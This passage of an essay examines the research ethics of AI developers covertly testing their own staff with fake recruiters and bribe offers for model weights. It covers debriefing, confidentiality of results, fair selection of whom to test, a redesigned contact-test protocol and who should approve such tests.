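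CAIDA's *ethical phishing experiments have to lie?* (2009), a blog post from an internet research group, objects that skipping the debriefing to avoid upsetting people uses their anger at deception as a reason to deceive them completely. The objection is fair. If people would be upset to learn what a researcher did to them, that is some evidence that they would have refused to take part, and a researcher who stays silent also avoids hearing this from them. The post also reports, based on conversations with security consultants, that many companies test their employees with fake phishing emails and never tell them.

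Skipping the debriefing also leaves some harm in place. The "senders" who thought they had a virus were already worried, and an explanation could reassure them. An employee who refused the bribe may be angry with her employer when she learns the truth, but it would be cruel to leave her afraid of a criminal group to avoid that. The argument for silence is strongest when someone never noticed the approach, as with a message that sat unread among forty others.

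Sommers and Miller would let researchers omit debriefing only if debriefing is impracticable, the deception is innocuous, and no reasonable person would object to having been part of the research. Even the contact test probably fails the first condition, because a company can easily write to its own staff.

When Finn returned to the question with Resnik in 2018, they accepted debriefing as part of an ethical phishing experiment. They advise researchers to choose a sample large enough to answer the research question but small enough to debrief in person. At 20 minutes each, debriefing 50 people takes about 17 hours, and debriefing 400 takes about 133. A developer unwilling to spend those hours could use a smaller sample, which would also deceive fewer people. For a contact test, a clear written notice and the offer of a conversation would probably be enough. The information test involves weeks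 of false friendship, and the people who went along with it should hear the truth from a person.

### When the unwelcome news is true

Stanley Milgram's experiment is the standard example of inflicted insight, the unwelcome self-knowledge that a study can force on people. His volunteers learned how far they would go in giving a stranger what they believed were electric shocks.

Debriefing is least able to help an employee who agrees to sell the model weights in a bribe test. The debriefer can truthfully tell him that there was no buyer, no $500,000 and no theft, but he still knowingly agreed to the sale. That gives him a reason to think badly of himself even after the debriefing, whereas the students in the suicide-note experiment had no reason left to believe their scores once they understood that the scores were false.

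Some of his conclusions may still be mistaken. He may decide that he is a thief at heart, but one "yes" to a huge offer is weak evidence of that. The test also stopped before he copied anything, so he never reached the point where he might have backed out. A good debriefer would tell him both things, but she should not say that most people accept such offers unless she knows that they do.

Researchers have sometimes considered a *deceptive debriefing*, which hides the real result to spare someone's feelings, for instance by telling an employee that the test had gone wrong and his answer meant nothing. This second deception might comfort him, but if he or a colleague found out, employees at the company would have no good reason to believe the next debriefing, even those who badly needed to hear that a threat was not real.

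The philosophers Lisa Bortolotti and Matteo Mameli have defended research that gives people self-knowledge they did not seek. They argue that, under suitable conditions, deceptive experiments need not do significant harm or seriously violate anyone's autonomy, and that for now there is no other effective way to learn about certain tendencies. Someone who discovers an unconscious bias, for example, can allow for it and make better decisions. Societies can also use the findings to improve education and policy.

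Bortolotti and Mameli also reject the idea that people have a right not to learn distressing things about themselves. A devout person may be deeply upset to learn that humans evolved through a blind physical process, but schools that teach evolution do not violate that person's rights. To the objection that nobody has to read a book about evolution, whereas the subject of a deceptive experiment has no choice, they answer that schoolchildren cannot really avoid the lesson either.

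In Milgram's follow-up survey, 84% of the former participants who answered said they were glad or very glad to have taken part, which gives some support to the view that debriefing repairs the harm. But they had volunteered for an experiment, though not for that one, and people who have done something shameful may prefer to think it served science.

The analogy with evolution is weaker for the bribe test. A biology teacher explains a fact that was already true of everybody, whereas the employer creates an occasion for one employee to do something shameful and then discusses it with him. Without the test, he might have gone his whole life without agreeing to betray anyone. It is also doubtful that he has learned much. If the offer was large enough to tempt many honest people, accepting it shows that he is like them, but he may take it as proof that he is worse.

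The benefits that Bortolotti and Mameli describe depend on what the company does after the test. An employee can use an insight to resist a real buyer only if he still has access to something worth selling, and a company that learned his name would probably have removed that access. The public benefits only if the company shares what it found, and a company worried about spies has reasons not to. Their argument applies better to an anonymous information test, where an engineer who learns that she gives away too much when flattered can use that the next time a stranger praises her work.

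### Three debriefings after an information test

Suppose an outside firm has run the information test on 60 engineers and agreed to give the employer only totals. One engineer reported the approach, another never answered the first message, and a third accepted $1,500 from the consultancy for two pages on training methods his team had abandoned.

The first engineer wrote her trial report, then went to the security team when the client wanted something confidential. She has been waiting for news since then and may wonder whether she is under investigation for writing the report at all. Somebody should tell her within a day that the approach was a test, that she did what the company hoped and that she may keep the fee. In its standard wording, Erasmus University Rotterdam (2023) promises participants their payment whether or not they let the researchers use their data, and the engineer's fee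 should be protected in the same way. The university also asks participants not to discuss the study with people who might still take part. The debriefer can make the same request until a stated date, but should exempt her family and anyone else she had told about the approach. She may be annoyed that she spent evenings writing a report for a client who did not exist, so the debriefer should probably apologise for the wasted time rather than give her a certificate for vigilance.

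The engineer who ignored the message needs little debriefing. A personal meeting would make a forgotten message seem important and might lead him to think he had failed something. The notice that goes to everyone at the end of the round is enough. It should describe the fake consultancy, give the overall results, and explain why the company could not ask people first. It should also say how to have one's result removed and whom to call. If he did notice the message and has been uneasy about it, he can compare the firm's name with the one in the notice to find out whether it was part of the test. If the names differ, he should report the message.

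The debriefer should come from the outside firm and see the third engineer in private on the day he sends the document. She should start with what will happen to him, because he will take in little else until he knows. The employer must have settled this before the test began. If it has reserved the right to punish him, the meeting is a disciplinary interview, and calling it a debriefing would be a further deception. She also has to be careful about promising anonymity, because the document goes to the security team and its contents may show who wrote it. Someone should check it for identifying details and remove them before the team receives it.

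She can then ask what he thought he was selling. If he believed the methods were common knowledge, he needs to know which were not. If he knew they were confidential, she should not pretend otherwise. She can also explain how the test worked on him, as in the process debriefing that Ross and colleagues used. The interview and the easy first report made the contact familiar, and each step made the next seem smaller. She should not tell him he had no choice, since some of his colleagues refused. She should offer him a counsellor who does not report to the company, and call again after two weeks, because Miketta and Friese found that effects could last at least that long. If he wants to withdraw his result, the firm can leave it out of the totals.

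### Real recruiters after fake ones

Debriefing teaches staff that some recruiters are fake, so they may mistake a real one for a test. Suppose a developer sends one fake approach a year to each of its 400 employees, and spies make 20 real approaches to the same staff in that time. An employee who gets a suspicious message then has good reason to think it is a test, because only one in 21 is real. She may not bother to report it, or may play along for fun. If the developer tested only 40 people a year, one suspicious approach in three would be real.

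A spy can fake a debriefing. When an employee refuses to answer a question, the spy can write back that she has just passed a security exercise, congratulate her and tell her there is no need to report anything. Staff who have received genuine debriefings will find this plausible. The company should therefore debrief staff through a channel they already know, never through the fake recruiter's account, and encourage them to check by calling the security team. Some will still be wary, because people who have just learned of one deception may suspect that the debriefing is a setup for another, as Greenspan and Loftus note.

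The notice at the end of a round also helps, because once it has listed every fake firm and announced that the round is over, employees know that any other approach did not come from the company. The security team can also mistake a real recruiter for a test, and may be more likely to than the staff because it knows a test is under way. It should investigate every report as though the recruiter were real until the outside firm confirms that the name is on its list.

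## Confidentiality, fair selection and the use of results

The outside firm has to record whom it approached and under which false name so that it can tell the security team whether a recruiter was fake. By the end of the round, it has also recorded how each person responded. An employer could use this record to estimate how often its staff accept such offers, which fits research standards, or to identify the individuals who accepted, which conflicts with them.

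Under eCFR's *Criteria for IRB approval of research*, a board must find that a study adequately protects subjects' privacy and keeps their data confidential where appropriate before approving it. *Ethical Issues in Occupational Health Research* recommends disclosing results in the least identifiable form that sound science allows. This takes almost nothing away from a study that measures a rate, since "20 of 400 accepted" is as useful without names, but a test meant to find would-be sellers has no result unless it identifies them.

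The right to withdraw data after a deception makes the conflict sharper. Suppose 20 of 400 employees accept an offer, and after the debriefing 10 of those 20 withdraw their results, along with 10 of the other 380. The firm is left with 10 acceptances among 380 people, which suggests an acceptance rate of 2.6% when the true rate was 5%. It can partly correct this by reporting that 20 people withdrew, without saying how they had responded. The true rate must then be between 2.5%, if none of them had accepted, and 7.5%, if all of them had. That range is precise enough for planning staff training, but a security team trying to identify sellers would have lost the results of half the people who accepted, quite possibly including the most dangerous.

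The two purposes also call for different tests. To measure a rate, the firm should approach each person in a random sample once, with the same offer. To catch someone, it would concentrate on the people most likely to accept, tailor the offer to each and keep trying, which would make any measured rate unreliable.

Employers may investigate people they have grounds to suspect, and a security team could rightly object that reporting only an overall rate does not stop a thief. But an investigation needs its own justification and fair procedure, and an employer cannot get either from research ethics by calling the investigation a study.

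### Keeping names from managers

Researchers usually start by coding the data. The firm gives each employee a number, stores the key that links numbers to names separately from the responses, and lets its analysts see only the numbers. Coded data are not anonymous, because anyone with the key can identify the employees.

For military and intelligence research on populations among whom US forces operate, the US Department of Energy's *Protection of Human Research Subjects* (2019) allows one organisation to remove the names from the data before another analyses it. The two may communicate only as far as necessary, and the analyst never receives the version with names. However, the sponsor can ask for the names to be restored after the project ends. A developer should adopt all of these rules except the last, and its contract should forbid the firm to restore names for anyone.

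Totals can also reveal how individuals responded. If the firm reports that one member of a six-person team accepted, the team's manager will try to guess who it was. Repeated reports can reveal a response even in a larger group. Suppose the firm reports 3 acceptances among 60 engineers, then corrects this to 2 among 59 because somebody withdrew. A manager who knows who withdrew, perhaps because that engineer complained about the test, can now tell that the engineer had accepted. The firm should therefore report only once, after the deadline for withdrawals, and only for groups of perhaps 20 or more.

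A senior colleague of the participants led a small Irish public-health study, *A snapshot on a journey from frustration to readiness*. An independent researcher from outside the organisation handled all communication and was the only person with access to the interview transcripts. The senior colleagues received anonymised, combined data and did not know who had taken part.

Managers can learn enough before a study begins to put participants' confidentiality at risk. *Research governance in England needs improvements to ensure participant and site confidentiality* describes health researchers who promise staff that their employer will not be able to identify them. Senior leaders at each site must approve the study first, so they may know the topic, the local investigator and the kinds of staff the researchers want. A developer's managers would know even more, since they commissioned the test.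 The outside firm should draw the sample itself and not tell the company whom it chose or when it will write to them.

A contract between the developer and the firm cannot override a court order. US law offers some research stronger protection through a Certificate of Confidentiality. Under a policy adopted in 2017, NIH, the main US funder of medical research, automatically gives a certificate to studies it funds if they collect identifiable, sensitive information (NIH, 2017). Other researchers can apply for one. The statute, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, bars certificate holders from giving a subject's name to anyone "not connected with the research". NIH's *Certificates of Confidentiality Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* state that this holds even against a subpoena.

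Certificates of Confidentiality are meant for information like the results of a recruitment test. NINDS's *Privacy Protection* mentions data that could damage people's finances or employability if disclosed. But a developer testing its own staff would probably not get a certificate. According to an archived US government page, *Certificates of Confidentiality (CoC)*, they are limited to health-related research that a board has approved under a federal assurance, and they are discretionary for studies without federal funding.

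The developer can copy some of the certificate's terms. Its contract could let employees sue the firm if it discloses their names. The consent wording that Woman's Hospital (2026) gives its researchers allows identifiable information to leave the study if the participant agrees. This exception matters more at work than in a clinic, because an employer could put heavy pressure on an engineer to agree. The developer should therefore promise never to ask. A contract would not stop a prosecutor from demanding the names while the firm still has them. The best substitute for a certificate is to destroy the key on a date set before the test, although the firm may have to keep it if a lawsuit has begun or seems likely.

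### What workplace guidance protects

The Energy Department's order is a useful comparison because the department is responsible for the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons and has had to guard against spies since it was founded. It still classes its own employees as vulnerable research subjects and requires researchers to keep data about them confidential.

The department's order covers research but not authorized national-security operations, so a counterintelligence officer at a weapons laboratory can still investigate a suspect. The department has kept research and investigations separate even though its secrets are extremely valuable, and it has not used secrecy as a reason to relax the protections. White and Ordaz (2015), in *DOE Institutional Official Letter*, reminded the laboratories that protecting employees from repercussions is especially important in sensitive projects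 whose details few people may know.

The usual safeguards for employees, such as keeping a refusal out of their appraisals, protect their choice about whether to take part in a study. NIH (2020) requires an independent observer when its own staff join a study run in their unit. Read literally, such rules would do little for an employee in a covert test, because she never decided whether to take part and the threat to her job comes from how she answered the recruiter.

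Other guidance does cover the confidentiality of employees' answers. In *Employees as Research Participants*, David Resnik asks employers and review boards to protect staff from breaches of confidentiality as well as from pressure to join. The University of Utah requires a specific confidentiality plan whenever employees take part in research, however low the risk. In an Australian trial of mental-health training, *A Brief Workplace Training Program to Support Help-Seeking for Mental Ill-Health*, the managers and human-resources staff who send the invitations have no access to participants' data, and the workplaces cannot find out who joined unless an employee tells them. An employee whose own employer has tempted her into a sackable offence seems to need at least as much protection as one who admits to depression.

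An older Department of Energy guide to studies of workers lists what a data plan should settle: who else may use the data, what to tell subjects about that use, how to handle names, and who receives the results. It also warns that the privacy risk grows when several studies cover the same workforce. A developer that tests its staff every year could compare the rounds and identify anyone who accepted twice, so it should assign new code numbers each round.

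These sources offer only piecemeal guidance, and hardly any were written with deception in mind. In *Ethical Inclusion of Health Care Workers in Covid‐19 Research*, Lynch, Lundin and Meagher (2021) found the guidance on including employees in research insufficient. A developer will therefore have to write much of its own policy.

### An engineer agrees to sell the weights

Suppose a developer has run the bribe test on the 40 engineers who have access to its model weights, even though the test fails the standards on other grounds. One engineer accepts the $500,000 and names the night when he could copy the weights. The outside firm knows who he is but has promised to report only totals, so the developer does not know.

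If the firm keeps its promise, it debriefs him, reports "one of 40" and later destroys the key. He agreed to steal the weights and can still reach them. This is less reckless than it sounds, because he had the same access before the test and, in the earlier invented example, accepting a huge offer raised the chance that someone was a would-be seller only from 1% to about 3%. The company has also learned that someone with this access can be bought, which is the most useful thing the test could show. From the next morning, it can require a second person to approve every copy made by any of the 40 engineers, without knowing which of them said yes.

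The company could use his name more gently by limiting his access without blaming him. It would move him to a project that does not involve the weights, keep his pay the same, and not say why. But the move would probably come to reflect badly on him, because colleagues and future employers notice when somebody leaves a company's most important project. The debriefer could instead tell him that he is free to ask for such a move himself, which some people in his position might welcome.

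There is a stronger case for referring him to the security team. Investigators could check whether he has copied anything before, and if he has, they might prevent a disaster. But the firm would be breaking its promise to him, and other employees would have no reason to believe the debriefer in the next round.

Dismissing an engineer who accepts the simulated offer would end his access at once and might deter others. It would also punish him for agreeing to a crime that his employer proposed. And it may not make the company safer, because he would still know valuable research ideas. He would also be angry, short of money and free to talk to recruiters, and a real one might approach him.

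Mouton and colleagues asked whether a tester may give an employer the names of staff who fell for a security test, and concluded that virtue ethics, utilitarianism and duty-based ethics would all allow it. But they also say that management should not take action against those employees, and recommend training them instead. The two positions are compatible only if managers can be trusted to follow this advice. A tester can advise a manager but can't control what the manager does with the names, so withholding them is a more reliable way to get the outcome Mouton and colleagues recommend.

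Research rules on unexpected discoveries do not give a security team an exception to confidentiality. Canadian policy requires researchers to disclose "material incidental findings" to participants, within the limits of their consent, as the Panel on Research Ethics' *How to Address Material Incidental Findings* explains. A typical case is a brain scan for a memory study that happens to show a tumour. The University of Waterloo's *Guideline for the Reporting of Incidental and Secondary Findings to Study Participants* (2014) quotes the policy's definition of such findings as discoveries "outside the scope of the research", but an engineer's acceptance of a bribe is within the scope of a test that measures whether people accept one. The researcher's duty is also to inform the participant, not the participant's employer, and the engineer already knows that he accepted.

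The firm could still discover something that really was incidental. The engineer might write back that another buyer has already paid him for part of the weights, or that someone is threatening his sister and he needs the money to get her out of the country. The test would not have created either situation, and if the message were true, other people could be in danger. Research confidentiality has limits for such cases. The American psychologists' code, for instance, allows disclosure without consent to protect others from harm, where the law permits it.

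A defensible exception would therefore be narrow. The firm would tell the security team about evidence of a real theft, recruiter or threat, but not about an agreement with its own fake buyer. The engineer may have invented the rival buyer to push up the price, so the security team should treat his message as a lead to check, not a confession.

The developer has to define this exception before the test. Once an engineer has been identified, everyone involved will have a reason to make another exception for that engineer, and with model weights at stake the reason will always sound good. The reviewer also needs the rule to judge the risk. If the firm may hand over names whenever it thinks the danger is serious enough, the reviewer should treat the test as one that reports names, which had about 18 times the expected harm in the earlier example.

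Staff also need to know about the exception. Canada's policy requires researchers to explain any disclosures they can foresee, both to the ethics board and to prospective participants. A developer could put the exception in its standing notice about fake recruiters. Without such a notice, staff cannot learn the limits of confidentiality before they are tested, which is another reason to have one.

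The law may impose its own exceptions. Companies that do classified work for the US government generally have to report adverse information about employees who hold clearances, so the developer might have to leave those employees out of the test. Destroying the record of an attempted crime could also cause the developer legal trouble. The developer should get legal advice on both points before it promises confidentiality, because withdrawing the promise later would be worse than never making it.

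Developers who know in advance that they could not accept leaving the engineer in their role should not promise confidentiality. They would be running a sting and would have to defend it as one, starting with what reason they had to suspect any of the 40.

### Whom to test

Under the Belmont principle of justice, researchers should share the burdens and benefits of research fairly. In a recruitment test, the employees who receive the fake offer bear the risk, while the benefit goes mainly to the company, and to the public if a stolen model would be dangerous. The tested employees are likely to gain, at most, some practice at spotting recruiters.

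Northeastern University's *Research involving employees* (2023) tells researchers not to choose employees for convenience, and to recruit from a "broad base" of suitable people rather than from their own subordinates. UNMC's *Research Involving Employees as Subjects* adds that a job must not include an obligation to be a research subject. A security team that tests contractors or receptionists first because it expects no complaints from them is not following this advice.

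Random selection is the fairest method for the contact test. Everyone has the same chance of receiving the message, the result applies to the whole company, and no one can take being chosen as a sign of suspicion. Random selection works badly when the test is meant to study a small group. If 40 people in a company of 1,000 have access to the model weights, a random sample of 40 employees will include only one or two of them on average.

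The developer can reasonably select participants by access when its question is about those 40 people. Lynch and colleagues regard frontline health workers as particularly relevant to Covid-19 research because of their exposure to the virus and the psychological strain of their work. Engineers with access to the weights are relevant to a study of theft for a similar reason. Most of these engineers are also well paid and could find other jobs, so they can bear the burden better than many of their colleagues. The main danger is that the same few people are tested repeatedly. The developer could draw names at random within the group and limit how often it approaches anyone.

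A real spy might instead look for people with debts, insecure visas or relatives in a country where the spy's employer can reach them. A security team could argue that a realistic test has to do the same.

The Belmont Report objects to choosing people for "their compromised position, or their manipulability" instead of for reasons directly related to the problem under study. This does not clearly rule out selecting manipulable staff for a study of recruitment by spies, because manipulability is the problem under study. But the report also raises the question of whether it is appropriate to place further burdens on people who are already burdened, which is a fairly clear reason not to single out vulnerable staff. Dismissal would hurt an engineer on a work visa or with large debts more than most colleagues, and the debts would also make the fake offer harder to refuse. Under the current Common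 Rule, as reproduced by the Social Security Administration, boards should be particularly alert to the problems of research on people who are vulnerable to pressure, including the economically disadvantaged.

Mouton and colleagues consider a similar case, in which a tester offers a minimum-wage employee far more than his salary in return for information. They find that this is wrong under virtue ethics and duty-based ethics but justified under utilitarianism, assuming the employee keeps his job and goes on to warn his colleagues. Without that assumption, most of the benefit disappears.

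Choosing whom to test by vulnerability can also make a group look riskier than it is. Suppose that 100 of a developer's 1,000 employees have close relatives in China, and that 5% of them would accept a certain offer, the same share as among the other 900. If the security team tests all 100 but only 90 of the others, it should expect about 5 acceptances from the first group and 4 or 5 from the second. Managers who saw only a list of the names could wrongly conclude that a tenth of the staff accounts for half of the problem, and they would then probably test that group even more heavily the following year. Selection by nationality or ancestry may also violate discrimination law.

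Before testing vulnerable employees, the company would have to identify them by looking into people's debts and compiling a list of their relatives abroad. A foreign intelligence service would want to steal such a list. If the company is worried about these employees, it can give them a confidential way to report threats and get help, which requires neither a list nor a fake recruiter.

Under the Department of Energy's older guidance, in *Foundations of an Ethical Framework*, researchers should tell workers why they were selected. In a covert test, the developer has to wait until the debriefing to give that explanation but can write it beforehand. A developer can easily tell employees that it drew names at random or tested everyone with access to the weights, but would find it hard to tell someone that it chose them because their mother lives in Chengdu.

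### Executives

Testers told Wheeler and Iversen that executives sometimes have themselves left out of tests, so the people who approve a recruitment test may be the least likely to face it. According to ITPro, the two researchers want company boards to demand that executives and other high-value targets be included.

AI developers have strong reasons to include executives in these tests, even apart from fairness. Executives know the company's plans, meet many strangers and are often invited to do paid advisory work. Excluding them would make the measured rate less useful and shift the whole burden of testing to their subordinates.

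An executive who has approved a test will be harder to surprise. The firm can reduce this problem by choosing the dates and cover stories itself and dealing with one contact, perhaps a member of the board of directors. Since a company may have only eight or ten executives, the firm should report their results only as part of a larger total. The rules about names must be the same for executives as for everyone else. If the company would want a chief scientist who took money from a fake consultancy to have a private debriefing and keep his post, it should treat a junior engineer the same way.

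## A recruitment test redesigned to meet the standards

Judged by research standards, only one of the four example tests could go ahead in something like its original form.

| Test | Consent | Risk | Debriefing | Use of results | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact test | A board could waive it, though a plain notice with an opt-out is better | Probably minimal | A written notice and the offer of a private talk | Totals are enough | Permit |
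| Information test | Each person has to agree beforehand | More than minimal, because of the false friendship and the danger to people's jobs | In person, with a second call two weeks later | Totals, mainly to improve training | Restrict to volunteers |
| Bribe test | A board could not waive it, and volunteers' answers would reveal little | More than minimal, because of guilt, fear and dismissal | Cannot undo a genuine "yes" | Names would cost people their jobs, and totals would rarely settle anything | Redesign |
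| Threat test | A board could not waive it, and relatives have not agreed either | Far more than minimal | Fear may outlast the explanation | No use would justify the harm | Refuse |

The contact test is acceptable because it resembles messages that staff already get, involves no improper request and works as well without names as with them. The information test relies on weeks of false friendship and ends with an invitation to break a promise, so only people who have agreed to that should face it. Their results will not represent the rest of the staff, but the participants may learn to recognise the technique. A university with a policy like Northwestern's would probably still be unable to take part.

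The bribe test leads people to agree to a crime, and a sample of ordinary size would probably not show whether anyone in the company would take a bribe. The developer is mainly worried that a bribed employee could get the weights out, and it can test that without offering anyone money. The developer should reject the threat test altogether, even with a gentler script, because the test only works if it frightens the employee.

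### A protocol for the contact test

Suppose a developer with 400 staff has written a half-hour course on recruiters and wants to know whether it works. A contact test that meets the standards could run as follows.

1. The developer writes down one question: are people who have taken the course more likely to report a recruiter's message within two weeks? It also writes down what it will do with each answer. If trained staff report clearly more often, everyone takes the course each year. If they do not, the developer rewrites the course or drops it.

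2. The developer checks that no honest method would answer the question. A survey records what people expect of themselves, which was a very poor guide to what Hofling's nurses did. The security team's log counts the approaches that staff reported but not those they ignored, so it cannot give a rate. Volunteers could search their inboxes for old approaches and count how many they reported, and the developer should try this first. It would give a rough picture of present habits, but suspicious approaches are probably too rare and too varied to show what a course changed.

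3. Every employee gets a notice at hiring and once a year, and at least a month before any message goes out. It might read: "During the next year an outside firm may write to you under a false name and offer you paid work. It will write once. It will never ask for confidential information, threaten you or mention your family. The company will see only totals. You can decline by telling the firm, which will not tell us. Please report every approach you get, including any you think is a test."

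4. The developer gives the course to a random half of its staff before the test and to the other half afterwards. Suppose 40 people decline the test. The firm leaves out another 60 at random to hide who declined. That leaves about 150 people in each half. If 30% of the untrained group report the message, the firm has a good chance of detecting a rise to about 46% in the trained group. With all 400 staff it could have detected a rise to 44%, so letting people refuse costs little.

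5. Everyone in the sample receives the same short message from an invented advisory firm, proposing a paid conversation about trends in the field. The message does not ask for secrets or for anything illegal. It contains no threats, names no colleague, and makes no use of debts, illness, visas or relatives. It goes to a work email address, because LinkedIn and similar sites forbid false identities and the Zurich researchers got into trouble partly for breaking a forum's rules.

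6. The test ends for each person when they reply or report the message, or after two weeks. The firm does not answer replies, however eager. If someone sends confidential information unasked, the firm deletes it and raises the matter with them privately at the debriefing. Anyone who reports the message learns within a day that it was a test, with a request to keep quiet until the round ends.

7. For each person, the firm records a code number, whether they had taken the course, and whether they reported, replied or did neither. It keeps the list of names separately. The security team will know who reported the message, but it cannot tell who failed to, because it does not know who received it.

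8. When the last person's two weeks are up, the company posts a notice on its usual internal channel. The notice identifies the false firm and sender, gives the dates, explains why the company ran the test, and offers everyone a private talk with someone from the outside firm. Staff then have two weeks to withdraw their results. After that the firm reports the totals once, to the staff as well as to managers, and destroys the names and replies.

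9. Approval expires six weeks after the first message. The firm stops earlier if the test seriously distresses someone, or if real recruiters start targeting the staff. A second round needs a new question and a new approval.

The developer would still need a board to waive or alter consent, since someone who overlooks a notice has not agreed to anything. But the board would be waiving much less than in the original contact test.

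The protocol also depends on the outside firm following it. *Don't include social engineering in penetration tests* (2017), a blog post about security testing, describes testers who threatened support staff when gentler methods failed. One tester followed an employee home about six times while trying to break into her home network, until she thought she had a stalker and called the police. She later quit. The author estimates that at least half of the tests that deceived staff involved borderline or plainly inappropriate behaviour. This is one person's experience, now almost a decade old, and the author allows that the true figure may be 5 or 10%. Even 5% would be too high for a test that must pose minimal risk. The contract should therefore forbid specific acts, and the firm should send only text that the reviewers have read.

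### A volunteer who plays the insider

The bribe test is meant to reveal whether an employee would accept a bribe. A developer can instead assume that one has accepted and test what happens next. *Don't include social engineering in penetration tests* recommends a design in which the company secretly picks an employee, explains the plan and gets their permission. The employee gives their login details to the testers, who then act as an intruder would after taking over the account. The security team might have 24 hours to notice before the employee alerts them.

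At an AI developer, the volunteer could be an engineer with access to model weights, playing someone who has taken the $500,000. Over two weeks she might ask for access to a model she does not work on, log in at three in the morning, and try to copy a file to an outside server. The file would be the same size as the real weights but contain random numbers. The testers would record which of these steps set off an alert, how long a person took to investigate, and whether the colleague who had to approve the copy asked why she wanted it.

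The developer learns more from this test than from the bribe test because the volunteer always accepts, so every run produces a result. Even a large bribe test might find no takers. Suppose the company's controls stop ten varied attempts out of ten. Controls that stopped only 74% of such attempts would stop ten in a row about one time in 20 (0.74^10 is about 5%), so the true rate is probably higher than 74%. If the controls miss the first attempt, the developer immediately has something to fix.

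The volunteer can give proper consent, because she knows the whole plan and can drop out. Nobody learns anything unwelcome about their own loyalty. But her colleagues and the security team still believe what they see is real, and a colleague who reports a friend may agonise over it first. The standing notice should therefore mention these tests too, and the results should not identify a colleague who missed a warning sign. The volunteer may ask for approval in the normal way, but she may not plead, offer favours or make up a story about a sick child. Those tactics would test whether a colleague will break the rules for her, and the colleague never agreed to such a test.

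She takes some risk herself. Ross and colleagues found that observers often keep a false impression after it is corrected, so people who saw her behaving suspiciously need to hear exactly which acts were staged. She also needs written authorisation and someone who can confirm it at any hour. Iowa's court administration hired two testers to break into a courthouse in 2019. Sheriff's officers arrested them there, and they went to jail despite carrying a letter of authorisation.

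A test that uses a volunteer cannot measure how many employees would accept a bribe or report one. The volunteer may be bolder than a real thief, because she does not risk prison, or clumsier, because no intelligence service has coached her. A real insider might also copy a little each week for a year, which a two-week test would not reproduce. The design works much better for theft of model weights than of research ideas, because an engineer who describes a training method over dinner leaves no trace in the logs. Open exercises, in which staff practise with a recruiter they know is fake, and anonymous surveys about real recruitment attempts can fill some of these gaps.

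### Who should approve the test

The security team should not approve its own recruitment test, and the rules for IRBs are a good starting point for deciding who should. The Common Rule requires a board to have at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution. A member with a conflicting interest may answer the board's questions but not otherwise take part in the review. The board may consult outside experts, who cannot vote. An institution's leaders may block a study the board has approved, but they may not approve one it has rejected. At a developer that copied these rules, the head of security could explain the test to the board without voting on it, and the chief executive could not overrule a refusal.

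A properly constituted board can still misunderstand a security study. Researchers once submitted deliberately flawed code to the open-source Linux kernel to see whether its maintainers would notice. Kohno, Acar and Loh point out in *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023) that both the researchers and their review board failed to recognize that the study involved human subjects. Like employees in a contact test, the maintainers were doing their normal work while someone secretly tested their vigilance. The researchers withdrew their paper after other researchers and open-source developers objected.

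Two reviewers can also each leave the ethical decision to the other. Macnish and van der Ham quote the statement that a conference committee attached to the paper on Encore, the censorship project that two university boards had declined to review. The committee wrote that it would have rejected the paper if the researchers had not consulted their boards, or if the boards had found the work unethical. It therefore gave weight to a judgement the boards had never made. A developer should give one body the final decision and make sure at least one of its members understands espionage.

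Some technology companies have set up their own review boards. Microsoft's research division has an IRB, and Facebook created an internal review process after the outcry over its emotion experiment. In 2016 two Facebook employees, Molly Jackman and Lauri Kanerva, described how managers with relevant expertise screened proposals and passed the harder ones to a group from several departments. Reviewers like these know the company well but depend on it for their jobs.

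Outside members are not much help if they can only give advice. In 2022 the ethics board of Axon, the maker of Taser stun guns, voted against a trial of drones armed with Tasers. The company soon announced that it would develop such drones for schools, and nine of the board's members resigned.

A developer could also hire one of the commercial IRBs that review drug trials, but these vary in quality. In 2009 congressional investigators revealed that they had sent three commercial boards a study of a fictitious surgical gel, which two rejected and one approved. A developer that hires a commercial board should therefore commit to one in advance and not try another if it rejects the test.

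Banks in Europe have a more developed framework for secret tests, called TIBER-EU. Hired testers attack a bank's live systems while most of its staff do not know about the test. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) calls for a control team that is as small as possible and independent of both the testers and the defenders. The team usually includes a senior executive and can halt the test at any time. If the defenders call the police, the team's leader should pause the test and clear up the confusion while revealing as little as possible. A developer would need someone to do the same if an employee reported the fake recruiter's message to the FBI.

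Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025), testers give the control team their web domains and email addresses beforehand, as far as they can, so that the team can tell the test from a real attack. The testers' plan must also set ethical boundaries for deceiving staff and explain how they will protect people's privacy.

The ECB (2025) also bars the people whom threat-intelligence companies assign to a test from doing other work at the same time that might create a conflict of interest. By the same reasoning, the firm that plays the fake recruiter should not also sell the developer a training course, because it would profit from a bad result.

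A public authority also appoints a test manager, who is independent of the bank. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), the manager must approve the control team's membership and can refuse to recognise a test that is unsafe or breaks the rules. The bank may still continue such a test for its own purposes, so the manager has less power than an IRB. The framework's risk rules mainly cover damage to systems and data rather than harm to employees. A developer could copy the control team to run a test day to day, but would still need a board to decide whether the test should happen.

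Researchers who want to publish a security study face another kind of review. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues examined the four leading computer-security conferences and interviewed 20 researchers for *Reflection, Education, Consistency*. By early 2026, USENIX Security, IEEE S&P and NDSS had research ethics committees, while ACM CCS left ethics review to the chairs responsible for each subject area. At the three conferences with committees, an ordinary reviewer flags a worrying paper and one or two committee members question its authors. The committee then advises the conference's chairs, who decide.

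In its guidelines for the August 2026 symposium, USENIX told researchers to consider carefully whether deception was necessary, and generally to debrief participants even after mild deception. It warned that IRB approval was not enough and that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to do the research. Every paper had to include an ethics appendix. For 2027, USENIX has made the appendix optional, though it strongly encourages one and can still reject papers on ethical grounds.

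Conference review comes after the researchers have run the study. A rejection may discourage the next team, but it cannot protect people who have already been through the experiment, and a developer that doesn't publish avoids conference review. Two senior researchers told Hantke and colleagues about a service that had answered authors' questions about ethics but closed because few people used it.

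A sensible panel for a developer might have five members: a research ethicist, an employment lawyer who does not act for the company, a former counterintelligence officer, an employee chosen by the staff, and someone with no background in security or research. Only the employee would work for the company, and the outside firm would leave that person out of the test. The company would pay the others the same fee whatever they decided, and could not dismiss them before their terms ended.

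The panel's members will sometimes disagree. Kohno and colleagues observe that reviewers can reach a deadlock without realising that some of them are weighing benefits against harms while others are asking what rights people have. A large enough estimate of the damage from a theft might persuade a member who thinks only about consequences to approve the bribe test, but it would not persuade one who thinks about rights. The panel could ask each member to assess a test both ways and approve it only if it passes both, as the contact test probably would.

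### Real spies follow no such rules

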